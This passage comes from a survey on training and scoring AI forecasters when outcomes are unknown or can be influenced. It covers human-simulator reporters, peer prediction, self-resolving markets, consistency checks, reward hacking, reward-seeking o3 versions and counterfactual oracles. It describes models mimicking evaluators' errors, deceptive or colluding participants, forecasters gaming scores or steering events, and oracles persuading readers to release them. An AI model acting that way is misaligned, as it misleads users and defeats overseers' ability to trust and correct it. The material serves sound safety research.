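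If people make predictable mistakes during training, the human simulator scores better. Suppose tampering misleads the judges on 20 of 1,000 training videos, so they record that the diamond is safe. On each of those videos, the direct translator gives a 2% probability that the diamond is safe and gets a Brier score of 0.96, while the human simulator gives 97% and gets 0.0009. Averaged over all 1,000 videos, the human simulator's score is better by 0.019. This advantage comes entirely from repeating the judges' mistakes, and it is nearly as large as the improvement Turtel and colleagues' model gained from its whole training.

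### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this worry as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world as a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables influence which others. The evaluator can't observe some of the variables, so the training reward can't depend on them directly. The AI system is asked for the value of a variable and earns a point if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. The answer is honest if it is the value the system considers most likely.

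An evaluator's mistakes are learnable if the system's best guess about the verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. One theorem says that, with such an evaluator, every system that answers optimally in training simulates the evaluator. This follows almost directly from the reward, since an honest answer loses points on questions where the two guesses differ. Real training never quite reaches the optimum, so a model might stay honest if such mistakes are rare, but the reward still pushes it towards predicting the verdict.

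The main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not distinguish between systems that do equally well in training, it may produce the simulator. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues construct two goals, telling the truth and matching the evaluator. The two goals have the same optimal answers on every training question, but different ones on questions the evaluator would get wrong.

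The theorem shows only that good behaviour in training can't by itself guarantee honesty, so an honest system could still be possible or even likely. Which reporter ordinary training would find is an empirical question, and Christiano and colleagues thought the answer was not obvious.

Developers could therefore look for a training method that isn't indifferent, such as rewarding a model partly for what they find inside it, or using training data that separates claims from reports of claims, which a later section discusses. Better instruments can also let evaluators check facts that were previously hidden. Astronomers could only infer that Neptune existed until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846.

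Breaking the tie between the two reporters is hard, though. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the state of the prediction model, on the idea that a human simulator would ignore much of that state. But a human simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without containing any hidden knowledge.

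Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the system makes no mistakes about what it observes. Relaxing the first assumption would probably make the problem worse, because it is unclear what counts as an honest answer when the question doesn't correspond to anything in the system's picture of the world. The theorem about learnable mistakes also assumes that answers affect only the reward, so it doesn't cover the self-fulfilling forecasts discussed earlier. Friedl and colleagues add that their results apply to systems without goals, such as the Scientist AI.

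Forecasters that give probabilities are in one way more vulnerable to wrong verdicts than the systems in these theorems. If an evaluator errs at random 5% of the time in each direction, the more likely answer is still more likely to be judged correct, so a system that names its best guess has no reason to change it. But a forecaster that thinks a claim has a 1% chance of being true gets its best expected score by reporting 5.9%, as the previous section showed.

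### Scoring answers against other answers

Peer prediction does without verdicts. It scores an answer by how much it helps to predict somebody else's answer to the same question. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use it to evaluate and train language models. Several models, the participants, answer a question. A separate scoring model then estimates how likely one participant's answer was, before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer it read receives

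ln P(other answer, given this answer) − ln P(other answer).

The scoring model doesn't have to know the right answer. The method relies on the fact that someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who doesn't understand it can't predict the answer of someone who does.

Suppose two models judge whether a curfew reduced burglary in each of many cities. The true answer is yes half the time, and each model independently gets it right 80% of the time. If both are honest, they agree on 68% of the cities. Once we know one model's answer, the probability that the other gives the same answer therefore rises from 50% to 68%. Each model earns 0.31 if the other's answer matches its own and loses 0.45 if it doesn't.

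| Behaviour | Answers match | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 68% | 0.066 |
| One answers at random | 50% | −0.069 for that model |
| One reverses its answers | 32% | −0.205 for that model |
| Both always say yes | 100% | 0 |
| Both reverse their answers | 68% | 0.066 |
| Both repeat one newspaper's view | 95% | 0.495 |

(Where only one model misbehaves, the scoring model still expects honest answers. Where both do, it has learned the pattern.)

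A simple reward for agreement would give the maximum score to two models that always say yes. Peer prediction gives them zero, because their answers were certain in advance. It also penalizes a model that lies while the other is honest. But two models that both reverse their answers score as well as two honest ones. If both repeat the local newspaper's view, with an occasional misreading, they score more than seven times as high as honest models, whether or not the newspaper is right.

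That last row seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues' first theorem, which adapts an older result. Under the theorem, if all the participants and scoring models share a prior, meaning the same initial beliefs about how everyone's private answers relate, then honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score. But the theorem assumes that a participant can only report or distort its own private answer. A language model can easily answer from some other source that its peers have also read, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

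The shared prior is also unrealistic, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Their second theorem replaces it with a large pool of participants and scoring models whose priors come from the same population. Honesty is then close to an equilibrium, because a lie that works on one scoring model won't work on most of them. Suppose the two constants that limit how far answers and priors can vary add up to 1. By the theorem's formula, about 7,900 participants and as many scoring models are then enough to keep the possible gain from lying below 0.01 with 95% probability for yes-or-no answers. For free text of up to about a thousand characters, the figure rises to roughly eight million. Far fewer may be enough, but the training experiment used four participants and one scoring model, so the theorem does little to support it.

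Even so, the experimental results are encouraging. Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions with known answers and withheld the answers from training. The participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and the scoring model was about a sixtieth the size of each copy. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model to give deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, and it regained most of its lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of an AI judge more than 50 times larger than the scoring model worked less well.

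Peer prediction also distinguished honest from deceptive answers when the participants were over 100 times larger than the scoring model, while an AI judge did worse than guessing against deceptive models only 5 to 20 times its size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak scoring model relies more on what it reads because it can't work out the answer itself, so misleading answers harm its predictions more.

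This advantage can disappear as the scoring model improves. With a scoring model of 0.5 billion parameters, the correlation between a participant's score and whether its answer was correct was 0.19. With one of 7 billion parameters it was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher, while an AI judge of the same size had a correlation of 0.24. These correlations are all low partly because an answer can only be right or wrong. The method also worked best in mathematics, where it is least needed, with a correlation of 0.80 between scores and accuracy. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The question of whether a curfew reduced burglary seems closer to these two subjects than to mathematics.

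Scoring can also reward deception when enough participants deceive. With a scoring model of 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones once two of the four participants deceived. With a much smaller scoring model, honest answers generally earned more until three of the four deceived, when the results were mixed. Qiu and colleagues' theorems don't cover collusion, which they call an open problem.

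### Models that make the same mistakes

Participants may share a false belief even if they don't collude. Peer prediction can't correct this, because a participant that reports the false belief is being honest, and its report helps to predict the others' answers.

Language models share a lot of errors. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, let ten copies of one model trade on questions about popular misconceptions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. For N forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ, they estimate the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth as

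N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

By this formula, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even a million would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.70, also about 1.4. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, and a single copy was right 70.2% of the time. Mixing models from different developers lowered the correlation to 0.40, which still limits any group to the equivalent of 2.5 independent forecasters. Questions about misconceptions may exaggerate the problem, since models probably pick up the same myths from the same texts. But Kota's AI resolvers in the previous section had similar correlations on ordinary market questions.

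Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a common training method that makes a model more likely to give the better of two answers. In one family of models with 8 billion parameters, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Qiu and colleagues use the same method to train on peer-prediction scores. Their training might therefore gradually make participants more alike and their agreement less informative, though nobody seems to have tested this.

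### Letting the last forecast settle the market

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market that needs no outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If a forecaster changed the probability from q₀ to q, and the final forecast is r, it receives

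r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Suppose a forecaster raises the probability that the curfew worked from 50% to 70%. It gains 0.167 if the market ends at 80% and loses 0.172 if it ends at 40%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, because too few forecasters come after them to score them fairly.

The flat fee is meant to stop forecasters from misleading the one who settles the market. In Srinivasan and colleagues' example, the first forecaster has weak evidence and believes 49%, though it could have received strong evidence that justified 99%. The second and last forecaster knows almost nothing and trusts the first one's report. If the first reports honestly, the second also says about 49%, and a plain logarithmic score against that forecast gives the first −0.693. If the first falsely reports 99%, the second copies it, which raises the first's score to −0.055.

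The lie no longer works when enough independent evidence arrives later, because the final forecaster can see that most of the evidence points elsewhere. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium and that any change from honest reporting lowers a forecaster's expected payment. Six later forecasters are enough, by their formula, if each one's evidence points the right way 80% of the time. The proof assumes that all forecasters share a prior, reason perfectly and have evidence that is independent given the truth. Copies of a language model clearly violate the last assumption. No number of copies is worth even two independent forecasters by Begin and colleagues' measure, far fewer than the six required, though the comparison is rough because their measure counts shared errors rather than pieces of evidence.

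The market also has equilibria that contain no information. If every forecaster after the first repeats the previous forecast, none of them improves on it, so they earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that this makes such equilibria unattractive, which is true for everyone except the first forecaster. If it says 99% and everybody repeats that, it earns 0.637, whereas an honest first forecaster that believes 80% would expect to earn 0.193. A variant that scores each forecaster against the forecast made a fixed number of places later is worse, because forecasters who take turns saying 0% and 100% could earn unlimited amounts.

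Somebody who wants a false answer on record, such as the mayor who ordered the curfew, could also trade to push up that answer's probability. In an ordinary market, other traders can profit by correcting the price, because bets are eventually settled by what happened. Here they profit only if later forecasters agree with the correction.

Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their design and called for experiments. *Self-resolving information markets* tested a related design in the laboratory and found that people traded much as they do on ordinary markets, apparently taking the question at face value. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical and describes such a market as a bubble with no underlying value. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly and was settled at its final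 prices because the replications took so long. But the traders had expected real results to settle it, so their accuracy is not evidence for self-resolving markets. The laboratory result may not carry over to AI systems, because a person may answer the question as asked out of habit, while a model trained on these payments learns whatever behaviour earns them.

### Looking for contradictions

A scorer can also find some errors in a forecaster's probabilities without knowing the outcome or consulting another forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the curfew reduced burglary and a 60% chance that it didn't. If it were willing to pay 60 cents for a bet on each claim that pays $1 if the claim is true, it would spend $1.20 and get back only $1, whichever claim was true. Replacing both forecasts with 50% would improve their combined Brier score from 0.52 to 0.50 in either case.

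Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this into a measure. They test ten logical rules, such as that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%, or that two wordings of the same claim must get the same probability. For each set of related questions, they calculate the largest profit that an arbitrageur, a trader who exploits inconsistent prices, could guarantee against the forecaster. Prices in their imaginary market move with each trade, so the profit on the curfew example is 0.04, not 0.20. They count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. A forecaster who gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation loses about that much. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, violated the negation rule by this standard on more than half of the sets.

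To see whether consistency indicates accuracy, Paleka and colleagues compared about a dozen forecasting systems on questions whose answers they knew.

| Measure of the forecaster | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | Correlation with Brier score, questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit, all rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Arbitrage profit, basic conditional rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
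| Arbitrage profit, negation rule | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Errors on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional rule, which tests whether the probability of one event given another fits with the other forecasts, tracked accuracy remarkably well. But across all the rules, arbitrage profit correlated with accuracy only slightly better than errors on a general knowledge exam did. Much of the correlation may exist because better models do better at most things. The sample was also small, and Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than always saying 50%.

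They also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their system asked a model several related questions and adjusted its answers until no arbitrage remained. This made the model more consistent on the rules they adjusted for, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. They warn that a model trained on the consistency measure could learn to score well on it without forecasting any better.

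A model that says 50% to everything obeys the negation and paraphrase rules but breaks the conditional one. A model that treats every basic claim as an independent coin flip, and so gives 25% to "both" and 75% to "either", obeys all ten rules, even though its forecasts contain no information about the world. A forecaster can also be consistent about something false. If it gives 95% to the curfew having worked and 5% to its having failed, no arbitrageur can profit from the pair, even if the curfew did nothing. The human simulator from the vault would also pass, as long as the people it imitates don't contradict themselves.

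Consistency checks are therefore better for finding bad forecasters than for confirming good ones, but they give results immediately. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and a developer can run them on a new model the day it is ready.

### Testing the substitutes on known answers

Developers can first test any of these methods on claims they can check, which is how Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the scoring model. If peer prediction reliably identifies the better forecasts of next month's burglary count, developers have some reason to trust it on claims about why the count fell.

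The reason is weaker than it looks, because a forecaster could be honest on claims someone can check and tell people what they expect to hear on the rest. Mixing the two kinds of claim prevents this only if the forecaster can't distinguish them, and a language model can easily distinguish a question about the number of burglaries from one about their cause.

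## Does training for accuracy produce a forecaster that exploits its scoring?

In the bank-run example, a newspaper's forecaster gets a better expected Brier score by printing 5% than by printing the fixed point of 20%. The score therefore creates an incentive to print 5%, but a trained model will do so only if the way the developer trains or designs it finds and favours that report.

| What the developer does | What the forecaster prints |
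|---|---|
| Corrects each forecast towards past outcomes | 20% |
| Has the forecaster compare possible reports and pick the one with the best expected score | 5% |
| Gives different versions to different newspapers and keeps the one with the best record | drifts towards 5% |
| Rewards it for its score on live questions | 5% if each attempt has its own outcome, about 20% if all attempts share one |
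| Trains it on past questions, then uses it on live ones | could be either |

A language model could compare reports in this way in its reasoning, without ever training on live questions.

The last row is open because a forecast can't change past events. On past questions, a model that reports what it believes gives the same answers as one that reports whatever will score best. The two models therefore get identical training scores, and their answers start to differ only once somebody publishes their forecasts.

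### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores several of these possibilities. A company has built a machine that learns to predict anything by reducing its errors. An intern worries that its answers will shape events, so that stocks rise whenever it says they will. A mathematician replies that the machine only moves towards what it should have said last time, rather than searching for predictions that make themselves true. This process might lead to a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it might also make the predictions cycle without settling.

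An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where people profit by knowing something others don't. Anyone who can cause a surprise therefore has a reason to do so, even by flooding the streets with jelly beans. At the end, a cluster of connections inside the machine turns out to be planning. It distorts some predictions for its own purposes, but the learning process keeps it because it is useful enough to make up for the errors.

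Demski doesn't endorse any one character's account. The mathematician's argument is strong for a machine that only adjusts itself to fit past data, but it doesn't cover cases where a developer also chooses between several machines.

### Selection can find what ordinary training misses

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested that case with very small learners. In one task, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the second number's error,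 so the total falls to about 1.25.

With ordinary gradient descent, learners almost never learned to give up accuracy on one number to control the other, because the method reduces error on the current step and the benefit arrives one step later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to make this trade, even though the measure of success hadn't changed.

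In another task, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. The learner was set up to maximize only its current reward, so it should always defect. A simple reinforcement learner did so, but selection among many learners often produced cooperation.

Even without selection, Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. Its previous move was usually the same as its current one, so cooperating seemed to earn the points that its earlier cooperation had produced.

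The third experiment simulated a news site whose recommender predicts what users will click. Users become more interested in whatever it shows them, and those who dislike it tend to leave. Selection among 20 recommenders raised accuracy faster than ordinary training did, but it also changed the users more. Above 60% accuracy, it changed them more even when the two methods were equally accurate.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that another learner received the benefit of each learner's influence. This mostly worked in the two small tasks but not on the simulated news site. In all three experiments, the researchers gave a simple learner an easy opportunity to benefit from its influence, so the results provide little evidence about how often selection would lead a large model to find one.

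A developer who picks forecasters by their live record gets much noisier feedback. Suppose the newspaper prints one version's forecast of 20% for some banks and another version's forecast of 5% for similar banks elsewhere. The versions' expected Brier scores differ by 0.011, and the developer would need about 5,300 forecasts from each before that gap reached twice its standard error. With fewer forecasts, selection would favour the misleading 5% version only slightly. The developer can remove this bias by scoring both versions on the same banks, because the 20% version then has the better expected score whichever forecast the newspaper prints.

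### Training on past questions

Most researchers train language-model forecasters on past events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, and later added 100,000 automatically generated ones, using the negative Brier score as the reward. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because a second pass would have let it learn what had happened. On 1,265 later questions, the best system had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.151 for the market price.

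The model could not choose its questions, but it could fail to answer. In training, a missing answer received a penalty of 1, the same as a forecast that was certain and wrong. In testing, it received 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. Under the testing penalty, a badly calibrated model could improve its expected score by not answering whenever 50% was closer to the true probability than its own forecast. The training penalty removes that incentive.

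The same experiments clearly show a model learning from a flaw in its reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard training method, subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score, as in the tariff example. It then divides the result by the standard deviation, so the score is no longer proper. Trained this way without other safeguards, the model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share fell to 7.9%, although the model now sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese.

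*AlphaBet* derives the size of this distortion. With many attempts per question, GRPO in effect divides the probability of each outcome by how much the attempts' scores would vary under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Take an event with a 10% chance, where half of the attempts say 5% and half say 15%. The standard deviation of their Brier scores is 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.01 if it is no. Training therefore pushes the model towards

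(0.1/0.09) / (0.1/0.09 + 0.9/0.01) ≈ 1.2%.

Even undistorted rewards can produce different forecasters. Turtel and colleagues (2026) trained the same model under five strictly proper scoring rules and tested each version on the same 965 questions. Two came from the "beta" family, which lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors count most.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Average answer length (tokens) |
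|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta, weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta, weighted towards 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

The version trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score, and the version trained on the Brier score narrowly had the best Brier score. The rule that concentrates on errors near 50% gave by far the worst calibration of the five. The rules differ in how strongly they penalize each departure from honesty, and a short training run mainly corrects the departures its rule penalizes most. The main comparison used one run per rule, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

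A forecaster can also earn much of the reward with little reasoning. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, list this among the main difficulties of training on forecasting questions. In the 2026 comparison, 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes, so answering 28.5% every time would have earned a Brier score of about 0.204. After training, the model gave low probabilities much more often, but it became only slightly better at distinguishing questions that resolved yes from those that resolved no. Under the Brier reward, the chance that it rated a random yes above a random no rose from 72% to 75%. Part of its gain probably came from learning that most of these questions resolve no. Relying on that pattern is legitimate for similar questions, but it would mislead users whose questions come from a different source.

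### When the model searches for its own evidence

*AlphaBet* trains a model to search for news as well as to give probabilities. The model revisits each of 1,028 Polymarket events on several dates before the event resolved, and on each date it can search only a stored collection of articles available by then. On one benchmark with several possible answers per question, training improved its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.771 for giving every answer the same probability.

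The paper proves that this reward is proper by comparing the model with an ideal forecaster that uses all the evidence available on each date. The difference between their expected scores is the sum of two losses, one from evidence the model didn't find and one from misjudging the evidence it did find. Maximising the score therefore minimises these losses, as long as no information from after the forecast date leaks into the searches. Such leaks can happen in backtests.

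The proof also assumes that the ideal forecaster's score stays constant, which is true here because the events are over. If the model could make events more predictable, the ideal forecaster's score would rise, and the model could improve its own score without reducing either loss.

One version of *AlphaBet* keeps notes from one date to the next, but training rewards each forecast only for its own accuracy. The paper leaves rewards that span several dates to future work. On live questions, such rewards would credit the model for an early action that made its later forecasts easier, much like the delayed benefit that selection favored in Krueger and colleagues' tasks.

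### Rewards from live questions

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on events that have not happened yet, so it lacks the main protection of the other studies, whose events were already over. Every evening, the system collects about 500 questions from 72 websites, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The model must search the web at least once before answering. The next evening, automatic resolvers look up the outcomes, and the system rewards the model with its negative Brier score. Over eight days, three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

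| Training study | Could the model affect which questions count? | The event? | The ruling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | only by not answering, at the maximum penalty | no, it was over | no, it was already fixed |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | only by not answering, at a similar penalty | no, it was over | no, the resolver never saw the forecast |
| *AlphaBet* | no, the researchers chose events and dates | no, it was over | no, it was already fixed |
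| *FutureWorld* | only by not answering, at the maximum penalty | in principle, but it could only search | hardly, since the resolvers read outside sources |

*FutureWorld* has a problem with selective settlement, though the model doesn't cause it. On average, 35.65% of the questions had no available answer at the scheduled time, and Han and colleagues discarded them. If, for example, answers arrive in time for 70% of the events that happen and 60% of those that don't, a model scored only on those answers does best by reporting 33% for an event with a 30% chance. The model can also find prediction-market prices in its searches, so some of its improvement may come from learning to copy them. Han and colleagues leave both problems for later work.

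The reward calculation matters more once a model can act. Han and colleagues use GRPO with four attempts at each question, all scored against the same outcome. If one attempt makes that outcome more predictable, the other attempts' scores improve too, so subtracting the group's average removes most of the credit. In the bank example, this brings the forecast back to about 20%. Zero-sum scoring against a copy similarly removed the reward for steering in Hudson's toy experiments.

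But training still rewards interference when the forecast takes it into account. Suppose a question has a 50% chance of resolving yes, and one of four attempts interferes to make yes certain. If all four report 50%, their scores are equal and training reinforces none of them. If the attempt that interfered reports 100%, its Brier score is 0 while the others score 0.25. It beats the group average by 0.19, so training makes that behaviour more likely.

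Some other methods don't cancel the shared benefit. ReMax, which produced the best system in the 2025 experiments, compares each attempt with a learned estimate of its score instead of with the other attempts. This was harmless on past questions, but on live ones it would leave some reward for making events predictable. A developer who switched methods for stability could therefore introduce this incentive by accident.

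### Picking the top of a leaderboard

Users and developers usually adopt whichever forecaster has the best record, which favours bold bets even if no forecaster can influence the events it predicts. Paleka and colleagues describe a test of forecasts made in September 2024 for events in 2025, such as whether the US government would resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November 2024. An honest forecaster estimates the chance of each event under either winner and averages the two, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. Another forecaster assumes that one party will win and answers every question accordingly. It does worse on average, but if its guess is right, it beats the honest forecaster on many questions at once.

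They also give a version with coins, in which a hidden fair coin decides whether a long series of flips will come up heads two thirds or one third of the time. Scores are logarithmic, and higher is better.

| Forecast for every flip | Score per flip if heads are common | Score per flip if tails are common | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% heads | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 33% heads | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
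| 50% heads | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster says 50% and has the best score on average, but over a long series one of the two gamblers nearly always beats it.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that no single election affects them all. In the coin example, a gambler has to guess right in more than 75.5% of the periods to beat the honest forecaster overall. With four periods, it has to be right every time, which has a 1 in 16 chance of happening. But if 16 gamblers enter and guess independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one finishes ahead of the honest forecaster, so the number of periods has to increase with the number of entrants.

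It is unclear whether current language models gamble like this. Paleka and colleagues note that the models' answers may not be consistent enough to apply one assumption across hundreds of questions. A model could also be overconfident about the election by chance, and selection would still favour it. If such a model could act in the world, it would have a large stake in the election, because hundreds of its scores would depend on the result.

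### Do trained models pursue the reward itself?

A model trained only on past questions might still exploit its score on live ones if it has learned to care about the score. Some evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning outside forecasting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

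A forecaster with this tendency would predict the resolver's ruling even when its user had asked about the event. But the result comes from a single run, and the researchers had to teach the models what the grader rewarded. A forecaster would have to infer this, although some forecasting prompts include the scoring rule. Models trained against AI judges have exploited the judges' errors without such instruction, but only under some conditions.

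*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of how traits spread during this kind of training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If that is right, a model trained only to forecast may be less concerning than a general-purpose model that has already learned to score well on thousands of other tasks. When forecasting is the only task, reporting what one believes works on every past question and requires no knowledge of the scoring rule.

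### The known cases involve people

*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, a collection from 2020, looks for real examples of the problems in Demski's story. In 2017, traders on the political betting site PredictIt apparently published a fake poll in which the singer Kid Rock led Michigan's sitting senator. The price of a share in the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then recovered to 70, though the traders' main motive may have been to fool journalists. In a contest to predict whether scientific findings would replicate, the organisers paid for some forecasts by peer prediction and found that about a third of the surveys in one round contained coordinated answers.

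Forecasts have also made themselves less accurate by changing events. A 2014 projection of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 helped prompt the international response that kept the number far lower.

All the cases in the collection involve people, markets or institutions, and none involves an AI forecaster that influenced how its own forecasts resolved. The collection also predates the language models that now compete with professional forecasters. Five years after the collection, Lee et al. still listed self-fulfilling predictions as a research challenge, and Xu et al. left methods for handling feedback between forecasts and outcomes to future work.

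Han and colleagues tracked accuracy, Brier scores and calibration. These usual measurements would not reveal that a model had interfered with an event, because they all improve if the interference succeeds and the model predicts the result. Developers would have to examine what the model did between reading the question and giving its forecast. In *FutureWorld* that is a short list of search queries, but they would have much more to check for an agent that can send messages or spend money.

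## Can training cut the link between a forecast and its later score?

Developers could train a forecaster so that influencing events never improves its score, instead of checking everything it does. One way is to score only the forecasts that nobody reads. Another is to train on a fixed record of the past and never use the results of a model's own forecasts to decide which model to keep.

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

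Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call the first design a counterfactual oracle. As a worst case, they assume that it could give an answer that would persuade its readers to release it, and that it would then receive the highest possible reward.

Suppose an operator wants forecasts for 1,000 Metaculus questions that are all due to resolve by June.

1. The forecaster gives a probability for every question.
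2. A random draw then decides, say with a 5% chance, whether to hide the whole batch.
3. If the draw comes up "hide", nobody ever reads the forecasts. An automatic system stores them, waits for Metaculus' rulings and rewards the forecaster with a proper score.
4. Otherwise, the operator gives the forecaster a reward of zero, shuts it down, and only then reads its answers.

The expected reward is the chance that the forecast is hidden multiplied by the expected score when it is hidden. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting the probability of each event given that nobody reads the forecast. Frightening or persuading readers can't raise its reward, because it is scored only when nobody reads the forecast. Random audits don't offer this protection, because people read the audited forecasts too.

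The drawback is that the published forecast describes what would happen if no one read it. Suppose the newspaper's first bank has a 15% chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. The oracle reports 15%, and printing that raises the true chance to 18.75%. A forecaster exploiting its Brier score has a larger error, because it prints 5% when the true chance is 16.25%. For the weaker bank, though, the oracle has the larger error. That bank has a 60% chance of a run if nothing is printed, so the oracle reports 60% and the true chance becomes 75%. The oracle is off by 15 points and the exploiting forecaster by 11. The oracle still causes less harm, since the exploiting forecaster raises the chance of a run to 84%.

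Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error when they trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate. The network learned only from rounds in which nobody read its forecasts, and its error in those rounds fell to zero, but the error remained when people read them.

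### What hiding costs

An operator who hides a batch of forecasts cannot use them. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same questions, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answers.

The forecaster also learns slowly, because only hidden forecasts are scored. *FutureWorld* collects about 500 live questions a day, so it could gather 10,000, as many as Turtel and colleagues first used in 2025, in 20 days. If each forecast had a 5% chance of being hidden, gathering 10,000 scored questions would take 400 days, and with a 1% chance it would take about five and a half years. A participant in the forum discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles* adds that giving zero reward when people read the answer could mislead the learner. For example, if the reward is the negative Brier score, zero is the highest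 possible reward, so every answer that people read gets a perfect score. Leaving those rounds out of training avoids this.

A forecast about an action can be scored in a hidden round only if someone takes the action in that round. For example, an oracle has a reason to predict well whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors test the treatment without seeing the oracle's answer. If they do, hiding the answer also removes the incentive to steer decisions, since a forecast can't sway doctors who haven't read it. But nobody will test a catastrophic action, so hidden rounds can't check a guardrail's warnings about such actions.

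*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle that uses its own model of the world to work out which answer would be most accurate if nobody read it. This design needs no real hidden rounds, so the operator can read every answer. However, the operator never observes an outcome that would show whether the model is right about a world without readers.

### Ordinary training on randomly chosen questions

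In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) argues that this design is close to ordinary machine learning. A hidden round is a training example. The forecaster answers, nobody sees the answer before the correct label is known, and a simple formula compares the two. Unlike training on old questions, the process never stops, and it draws its examples at random from the questions people are asking now.

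Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why the draw that picks training questions comes after the forecaster answers. A forecaster that can't tell which questions will become training examples can't behave well on those alone, whereas a model trained only on old questions might be able to tell them from live ones. But this guarantee covers only how the forecaster answers, and doesn't make its answers accurate once people have read them.

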